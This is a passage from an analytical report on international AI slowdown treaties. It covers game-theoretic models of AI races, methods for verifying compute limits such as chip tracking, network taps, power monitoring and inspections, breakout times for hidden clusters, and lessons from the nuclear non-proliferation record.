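If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls "subversion". The laggard is harder to restrain than the leader because the leader stays ahead if both pause. The halt draft would erase that lead, which gives the leader more reason to refuse.

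### Adding inspectors

Inspections can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose p is again 0.1, and inspectors catch a state that cheats with probability d, early enough for both states to return to an open race on even terms. The cheating state then expects 7(1 − d) + 0.25d points. Keeping the agreement yields 5 points, which is more than cheating yields if d exceeds about 30 per cent. The next section covers whether real inspectors could catch cheating that often and that early.

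A low detection rate is enough only if detection comes early. If a cheating state already had a 75 per cent chance of winning by the time inspectors caught it, the required rate would rise to 59 per cent. Above about an 85 per cent chance, even certain detection would not deter it. False alarms also weaken restraint, because an honest state that may face a race anyway has less to lose by cheating. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state one time in ten, and each accusation started a race, the required rate would be 37 per cent instead of 30.

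### Why repetition may not help

Suppose the two states choose again each year, as the bakers do each Sunday, and that any cheating leads to open racing in every later year. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that keeps the agreement gets R every year, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

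δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P) = (7 − 5) ÷ (7 − 0.25) ≈ 0.30

This equals the detection rate, because in both cases a side that cheats gives up R for a mixture of T and P. Most governments care about next year at least 30 per cent as much as they care about this year, so restraint looks easy to maintain.

But retaliation works only if there is a next round. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash as saying of the race, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If one win settles the contest for good, a state that cheats can expect 7 every year, compared with 5 for an honest state. Patience then increases the value of cheating and honesty by the same proportion, so no discount factor is high enough to make honesty the better choice.

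In the cases in between, a successful cheat settles the contest with probability w, and the condition becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.30. For a government with a discount factor of 0.9, restraint holds if w is below about 67 per cent. If AI advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, w is low and the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. If an intelligence explosion could bring lasting dominance, w is high and the parties have to catch cheating before it succeeds.

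### What makes a race more reckless

So far p has been fixed, but racers can lower it by taking more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

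Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won without the cut with probability 1/n, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε without any benefit. The expected gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

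Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
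| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer of them. Larger differences in capability between teams also help, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks. Treaty inspections could therefore make the race more dangerous, because they would show each government how close its rival was.

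Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that openness is usually less harmful than this. They added luck to the model through a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A state with a lead of 0.5 has a 73 per cent chance of winning if m is 2 and 99 per cent if m is 10. Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to change the result.

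Whether openness is safer than secrecy depends on the same parameter. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is riskier than secrecy only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, openness becomes the riskier option at m = 6. This finding removes much of the worry about inspections, but a small lead might decide the outcome of a final sprint to superintelligence.

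They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | States close in capability | States far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's hidden nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | States without nuclear weapons under the NPT: low risk |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed their country was far behind and built missiles rapidly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Inspections might have prevented that mistake. However, researchers chose the four cases to illustrate a model, so the cases cannot be used to test it.

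### When safer technology makes a race more likely

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets a state wait until the technology is safer, which neither of these models allows. Two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period they can wait, use a cautious version of a new technology, or use the most powerful version they can build. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the contest and to cause a shared disaster. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology safely, but its rival may act first.

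In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use the powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent, a state that is behind can wait, and above 20 per cent the leader can wait as well. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

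The worked example has the same weakness. At p = 0.2, racing alone is worth 4, less than the 5 each state gets from mutual restraint, so restraint is stable. If researchers reduce p to 0.15, racing alone is worth 5.5, and restraint fails unless inspectors can deter cheating. Both states would then race, and each would expect about −0.9. A halt meant to give researchers time to work on alignment could break down because they had made some progress but not enough.

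Stafford and colleagues also found that enmity never makes a race safer, but a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile and fairly capable laggard uses it at once, because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete with a version of the technology that it understood better. Export controls that keep a hostile rival slightly behind might therefore make it more reckless, while controls that leave it far behind might lead it to give up.

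### Going slightly past the limit

A state that signs a treaty might break it only slightly, by training a model just over the permitted size, rather than racing without restraint. There is a simple argument that each side always gains by doing this, wherever the two set the limit.

Suppose the two states set the limit where one more small step by either would bring them no further combined benefit. For example, a step might gain the cheating state 2 points, take 1 point from its rival, and add two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe would lower each state's payoff from 5 to −20, so the added risk lowers each state's expected payoff by 0.5 points. The gains and losses sum to zero, but the cheating state comes out 1.5 points ahead because its rival bears most of the losses. If both states thought AI more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but each could still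 gain by exceeding it.

This is correct for a single, unseen step when risk rises smoothly, but not if the danger jumps at the limit. If the step added ten percentage points to the risk, the cheating side would lose 2.5 points and gain only 2. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI rises smoothly, so a treaty should not depend on a jump.

The argument also ignores the rival's response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any moment, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, at less than the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. In the "pacing equilibrium", companies that are level advance together at the speed of safety research. If one edges ahead, the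 other races to catch up, so a small lead soon disappears. Expecting this can deter a company from small breaches even if the risk of disaster rises smoothly from zero.

The equilibrium exists only if the danger is high enough. In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is constant whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Then:

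- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing in this way, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that rate and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. Safety progress helps cooperation here because it lets companies advance sooner without risk, so they give up less by pacing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety progress can hurt cooperation because it makes a reckless attempt less likely to end in disaster, and so more attractive. A treaty would benefit more from the first kind of progress, which lets its parties raise the limit safely.

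Companies could also threaten to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the danger is not too high, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both companies do better by pacing than by racing. But a government might not carry out such a threat over a small violation, so a promise to match the rival's violation is easier to believe. In the worked example, a government that carried out the threat would give up an agreement worth 5 points a year for a race worth 0.25, to punish a violation that had lost it 1.5 points.

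Either response requires each side to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies whose new models stay hidden until release. A company that cheats builds a lead before its rival finds out, and keeps it afterwards. At moderate levels of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Under a treaty, inspectors would need to examine models in development as well as those on sale.

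### When rivals disagree about the danger

The worked example uses the same p for both states, but in practice each government acts on its own estimate. Suppose one thinks p is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.1. The sceptical state will race whatever its rival does. The worried state knows this and races too, even though it considers the race disastrous, because by its own estimate racing brings −4.25 and holding back alone brings −9.5.

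Two worried states can also race if neither knows that the other is worried. Suppose each puts the chance that its rival is a sceptic at 30 per cent. That is below the 43 per cent limit, so both might hold back. But a worried rival might also race because it has the same doubt. If each state puts the chance of a worried rival racing at 20 per cent, the total chance that its rival races is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 44 per cent, and restraint fails. Shared scientific assessments might therefore help by showing each government what the other believes, even if they change nobody's mind. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate on common knowledge of the risks.

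*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* nevertheless assumes that both countries see the risks and benefits alike, and leaves differing beliefs to future work. This is a serious gap, because governments may disagree about the danger more than about anything else in the model. A later section covers what American and Chinese leaders say about the danger.

The worried state could compensate the sceptic for holding back. The sceptic expects 7 from racing alone and 5 from restraint, so a transfer of slightly more than 2 points would change its choice. The worried state would keep almost 3, which is better than the −4.25 it expects from a race or the 1 it would expect from racing alone. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar bargain, in which a laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, since each side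 loses by ending it. When the rewards of technological leadership are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Transferring AI technology might help the laggard to cheat, so transferring other goods would be safer.

Inspections can also make up for disagreement about the danger, but the less worried a state is, the more likely they must be to detect cheating. A state that puts p at 0.1 will keep the agreement only if the chance of detection is at least 30 per cent. The threshold rises to 49 per cent at p = 0.05, and to 67 per cent for a government that sees no danger. Even that government might comply, provided inspectors would catch a cheating state before it gained a lead.

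## Whether cheating could be detected in time

In the last section's worked example, restraint held if inspectors caught a cheating state about 30 per cent of the time, provided they caught it before it had gained much of a lead. An AI treaty could therefore survive inspections that often miss cheating more easily than inspections that find it late.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state uses its declared computing as it says, and that it has no large amount of undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors need to know whether a developer made a model the way it reported, and whether the model passes the tests the treaty requires. Undeclared computing could be unreported work in a known data centre or an unreported data centre.

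### Six ways of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and described six approaches that work largely independently of each other. The table gives their assessment as of July 2025.

| Approach | What it observes | Readiness | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Secure, openly checked designs, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |
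| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips after more development | The taps themselves, and a way to prove from the traffic that a cluster did only its declared work |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Could be added to existing chips after more development | Good predictions of how much power a job should draw, tests for faked jobs, and tamper-proof enclosures |
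| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Nearly ready | Protection for employees against their own government |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Nearly ready | Better lie detection, which governments could also abuse |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | In use already | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |

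Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one approach could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover each other's weak points. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. But they expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

One technical method is the network tap, a passive splitter on an optical cable that records the data passing between chips. The data centre's owner keeps the record but gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors later pick pieces of the record at random and have the computation repeated on separate machines, in a room with no outside connection. If the results differ from the record, the owner has lied about the work. *A system overview for near term low trust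 AI compute verification* describes a design like this that doesn't require a chip both sides trust.

Inspectors can reduce their work by repeating a random sample of the record instead of all of it. If the owner has falsified a fraction f of the record and inspectors repeat k pieces, the chance that they repeat at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1 per cent of the record is false, repeating 300 pieces gives them a 95 per cent chance of including a false one.

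Sensors help with a different problem, work missing from the record altogether. Inspectors estimate from power use how much computing a site did, then subtract the work they have verified to see what is left. This method resembles the IAEA's material balance and has the same weakness at large sites. If each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 100,000 chips do about 3 × 10²⁷ in a year. Inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of that would still be missing 3 × 10²⁵, or thirty times the halt draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run. To rule out a single forbidden run, they would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent. Under the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP used in two other proposals, 99 per cent would be more than enough.

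This probably explains why the halt draft requires operators to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot identify. *How to Catch a GPU* also treats a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because the operator can cut power to a whole site from one place.

Some cruder methods reveal less about the work. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a very slow external one, which could carry text to customers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. A developer might also split a large job into smaller ones that each stay below a legal limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in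 AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably notice this.

### When the methods would be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, similarly judge that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres if they adopted them immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in every data centre, and another data centre that both sides have checked and trust to analyse secret information. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to stay limited even after five years.

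They reached the favourable answer under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover even the secret work that armies and intelligence agencies do with AI. Their conclusion is therefore more robust than most in this field, but it depends on governments making the effort, and AI can change a lot in five years.

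*AI 2040*'s supporters are more optimistic about timing. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They made an exception for one kind of secure processor, mounted beside an AI chip to record or restrict its work, which they thought could be designed and tested in under two years. The estimates differ partly because a first usable device takes less time to build than a system that can withstand a hostile government.

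Work on hardware continued in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, from the same Oxford group, specifies a gateway that would copy everything entering or leaving a cluster and remove ways to smuggle out hidden messages. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes tools under construction and asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check, because some tools can check only one claim. Engineers need negotiators to answer that question before they can finish the tools.

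If governments wanted a treaty before the devices were ready, they could use inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately. They find that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. *Article VII*, the section on chip use in the annotated draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, would also rely on people at first, because owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* goes further and proposes whole-laboratory inspections, which could enforce detailed limits on AI development.

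Giving inspectors this much access would make it easier to steal a rival's secrets, and a monitoring system that can switch chips off gives great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Their six approaches cover computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The halt draft would require far more monitoring because it regulates anything above 16 H100s.

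### What people might reveal

Whistleblowers and interviews can expose any kind of violation, from a hidden data centre to a false test result, and they have precedents in other treaties. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many people work on a secret project. If each member has a 0.3 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 members has a 95 per cent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 50 members has a 14 per cent chance. The 0.3 per cent is invented, and a government could lower it by choosing loyal staff and threatening anyone who might talk. This would probably be easier in China than in the United States, as discussed in the section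 on deterrence.

Intelligence agencies can watch a state without its permission. Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, but rarely what its computers are doing. Agencies also dislike revealing their sources, so a government may know that its rival is cheating but be unable to prove it to others.

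People are the main source of evidence about research, too, because a new idea doesn't show up in electricity use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research. They include ways to find covert projects, watch risky organisations, check declared chips and keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. The paper ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits.

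### Finding chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can look for hidden data centres or follow the chips that would go into them. Scher and Thiergart recommend following the chips, because few companies make them and many small sites can now work together as one. If the parties tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for chips made before the treaty began.

That search would start from incomplete records. *How to Catch a GPU* draws on figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work would probably trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large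 data centres, compiled from public sources, covers the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips.

Evasion of American export controls shows how chips go missing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) collected reports of smuggling into China, including one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The founder of a Chinese start-up estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. American authorities have responded by secretly placing location trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. A treaty could do better if Beijing sincerely helped to stop the trade instead of benefiting from it.

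Inspectors' chances of finding a data centre depend mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed every one below. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. It does not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. The threshold of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

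Electricity records might expose much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use that much on average, and most businesses use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, six had a load as steady as an AI cluster's, and inspectors could visit buildings like these.

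Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent.

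A cluster that shares a larger business's electricity supply is harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit the possible hosts. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in two years takes about 20,000 H100s, or 1,250 clusters of 16. Under the same sampling formula, inspectors who visited one possible host in 400, chosen at random, would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one cluster. Splitting a project into small sites makes each site harder to spot but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall finds that many scenarios would require roughly 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

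These results are encouraging for detecting private evaders, the case Parshall had in mind, but they are much weaker evidence that inspectors could detect cheating by a government. The data are American, the analysis leaves out sites that generate their own power, and inspectors looking for a Chinese state project would be relying on records from Chinese utilities. A state that hid a data centre could presumably also falsify its electricity records.

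### The estimates behind *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two powers could trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give a figure of about 99 per cent for the compute in large data centres that states could declare. *How to Catch a GPU* uses public records to trace 78 per cent, and only to their owners. Governments could trace more because they could demand sales records and inspect sites. But the 98.5 per cent figure is a forecast of what a well-run search would achieve, and no one has carried one out.

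*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an 80 per cent chance that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, with a median estimate of 0.5 per cent. The forecast assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. An American covert project could probably hide about as much, though the paper studies that case less closely.

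Even 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted would be about 300,000. If they were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than six weeks. The paper's estimate is nevertheless that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Producing a superintelligence takes more than one training run, because the project also has to discover better methods through many experiments. In the modelled case, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the rest of the world has around 200 million. The estimate is therefore of how long a small project would take to overtake large ones. Under a halt, where the limit stays fixed, the same project would exceed the limit within hours or days.

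The percentage also becomes less reassuring as the industry grows, since 1.5 per cent of 20 million chips is 300,000, while 1.5 per cent of 200 million is 3 million. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that inspectors would have to miss a smaller share each year to keep the hidden amount constant.

The AI Futures Project's scenario, as quoted by a reader of the group's announcement, gives a covert Chinese project a "less than 10%" chance of both staying hidden and progressing quickly enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth attempting. The co-author's overall estimate is higher, at around 20 per cent, but it covers more outcomes, including cases in which a covert project is merely on course to overtake the deal and forces the other side to react. The co-author also thinks it possible that neither government will attempt a large covert project. Members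 of the team had different intuitions about the question and remain substantially uncertain.

The reader objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. If China signed and cheated, American progress would slow whether or not the secret project succeeded, so the reader thought cheating much more likely than the authors did. But the reader conflated the chance that China tries to cheat with the chance that it succeeds, and overlooked that China would get the same American slowdown by complying. Cheating adds only a small chance of winning, and whether that is worth pursuing depends on the penalty for getting caught.

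In the last section's worked example, with the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, keeping the agreement was worth 5 points, winning alone was worth 7, and an open race was worth 0.25. Suppose a covert project has a 10 per cent chance of success. If failure leads to an open race, cheating is worth (0.1 × 7) + (0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.9 points, far less than the 5 points from keeping the agreement. If failure brings no penalty and the agreement carries on, cheating is worth (0.1 × 7) + (0.9 × 5), or 5.2 points, slightly more than honesty. A penalty of a quarter of a point would reverse this. The objection is therefore strong only against a treaty whose members overlook violations, because even a mild penalty weakens it if applied reliably.

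### What "in time" means

The IAEA's one-month deadline for highly enriched uranium gives governments a chance to react before the material becomes a bomb. Under an AI treaty, the total time needed to notice, confirm and stop a violation must likewise be shorter than the breakout time.

Breakout time for AI depends on the number of chips and the limit on computation. The table uses the halt draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the looser limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second without interruption, so real projects would take longer.

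| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | What could reveal the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Its own electricity meter, or a visit |
| 100 | 4 months | 300 years | Electricity records, informants |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Electricity records, informants |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites, unless the state conceals it |
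| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Many sources; very hard to conceal |

Under the looser limit, large projects are easy to see and small ones take so long that inspectors have years to find them. The worrying projects are those with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Under the stricter limit, a project of 1,000 chips could break the rules in less than two weeks. Once the Council has agreed to act, the draft's deadlines for admitting inspectors and answering an accusation still add up to about six days.

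But crossing the stricter limit would not by itself be dangerous, since models such as DeepSeek-R1 had crossed it by 2025. The draft sets the limit far below the suspected danger so that governments would have time to act after someone crossed it. The IAEA has a smaller margin, because its unit of concern is roughly enough nuclear material for one bomb.

Breakout could be much faster from declared sites than from hidden ones. A government that expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the stricter limit within hours. Monthly visits, which are frequent enough for uranium, would be too late to catch this. The chips would need continuous monitoring, or would have to stop working when monitoring stopped.

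Parshall calculates how long inspectors have to find a covert training run. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date gains computing time by starting earlier, but must use older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g, a run lasting T years achieves effective computing proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty, chips improve by 6 per cent a year for the same money, algorithms by 50 per cent and budgets by 3 per cent. That makes g about 0.49, so the longest run worth starting takes about two years.

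Outside such a treaty, chips improve by about 37 per cent a year and algorithms improve threefold. Those two rates alone make g, the combined growth rate, about 1.4 and reduce the longest worthwhile training run to between eight and nine months. A treaty that slows research makes longer runs worthwhile, which gives inspectors more time to detect them.

Detecting cheating may not help if governments won't act on it. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* warns that the people in charge can explain away evidence of cheating. A leader who has staked a career on the agreement has a motive to do this, and most evidence of cheating on AI will be less clear than a bomb test.

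### How progress wears down the limits

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if the number of hidden chips stays the same. After about four years of algorithmic progress at the present rate, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁷ FLOP model in four months instead of 32 years. If a ban on research held the improvement to 50 per cent a year, that reduction in training time would take more than 11 years to achieve.

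Some discoveries might need very little compute. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter expected researchers to publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and argued that limits on large data centres could not prevent this. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so a small laboratory is unlikely to make such a leap. A third asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials, working in each other's laboratories, both learned of such an algorithm. Each government could then run it in secret, and the deal would last only if both feared the result too much to do so. The first commenter agreed that this would be very bad news. None of the inspection methods in these proposals would solve the problem.

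Chips are also getting cheaper and more efficient, so the same amount of computing fits in a smaller building and draws less power. So far, this helps an evader only modestly. By Parshall's figures, the most efficient current chips use about half as much power as H100s for the same work, and they need specialised cooling. Training across scattered sites is a larger concern, because it makes both satellite searches and network speed limits less effective. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run.

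Decentralised training is still far from the frontier. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. Treaty writers can also make the technique more expensive. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* finds that limiting the total memory of unregistered clusters nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces the evader to use five times as many sites.

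Models already released for download are harder to deal with. A covert project that starts from one of them skips most of the training, and no chip register records who has a copy. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could reach the halt draft's cap on further training of such models in about ten weeks, so the cap works only if almost every chip is in a monitored site. Running a released model takes no training, and hidden chips could run many copies of it to do research. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty may eventually have to govern how people modify and use models as well as how they first train them.

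Negotiators can respond to any kind of progress by lowering the limits, but each reduction gives inspectors more places to search. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the search for hidden sites would fail first, while the tracking of new chips and the monitoring of declared ones would hold up better. It cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The estimate covers only buildings known to be data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smaller ones.

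## What the nuclear non-proliferation record shows

Nuclear inspectors have also had to search for hidden sites, and governments have had to decide what to do when inspectors found one. Their record with the NPT goes back more than fifty years. Before the NPT, the United States proposed a much more ambitious system of control but failed to get it adopted.

### The plan that came first

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would have run every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make fissile material. Countries would have kept only the safe uses. The Security Council would have punished violators, and no member could have used a veto to protect them. The United States would have given up its own bombs once the controls were working.

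Hatz draws on a history by Zaidi and Dafoe, who describe the late 1940s as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Before Baruch spoke, the physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, and an official American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, had proposed a similar authority.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying atomic weapons first and arranging controls later. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the American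 plan that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. All of these probably contributed, but negotiators of an AI treaty could do most about Moscow's complaint. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The joint slowdown in *AI 2040* would let the United States keep its lead in compute, so Beijing could object to it as Moscow did in 1946. The halt draft avoids that objection by setting the same limits for both countries.

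The 1940s also give supporters of a national lead in AI reason to doubt that it would last. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end it. Ord argues that an AI project as secure as the Los Alamos bomb laboratory would still leak its key ideas. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety research.

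### What had changed by 1968

When the NPT opened for signature, each superpower could destroy the other, and both expected to be less safe if more countries acquired the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep it from West Germany. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. The treaty also required much less of them than the Baruch Plan would have, since they kept their weapons and accepted no compulsory inspections.

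Finke puts more weight on what leaders believed. Kennedy reportedly thought there had been at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. Finke argues that governments feared such a war enough to accept international inspections they would otherwise have considered too costly or too great an intrusion on their sovereignty. This fear may explain why smaller states opened their plants to inspectors. The superpowers were just as frightened, but they used the treaty mainly to restrict other countries.

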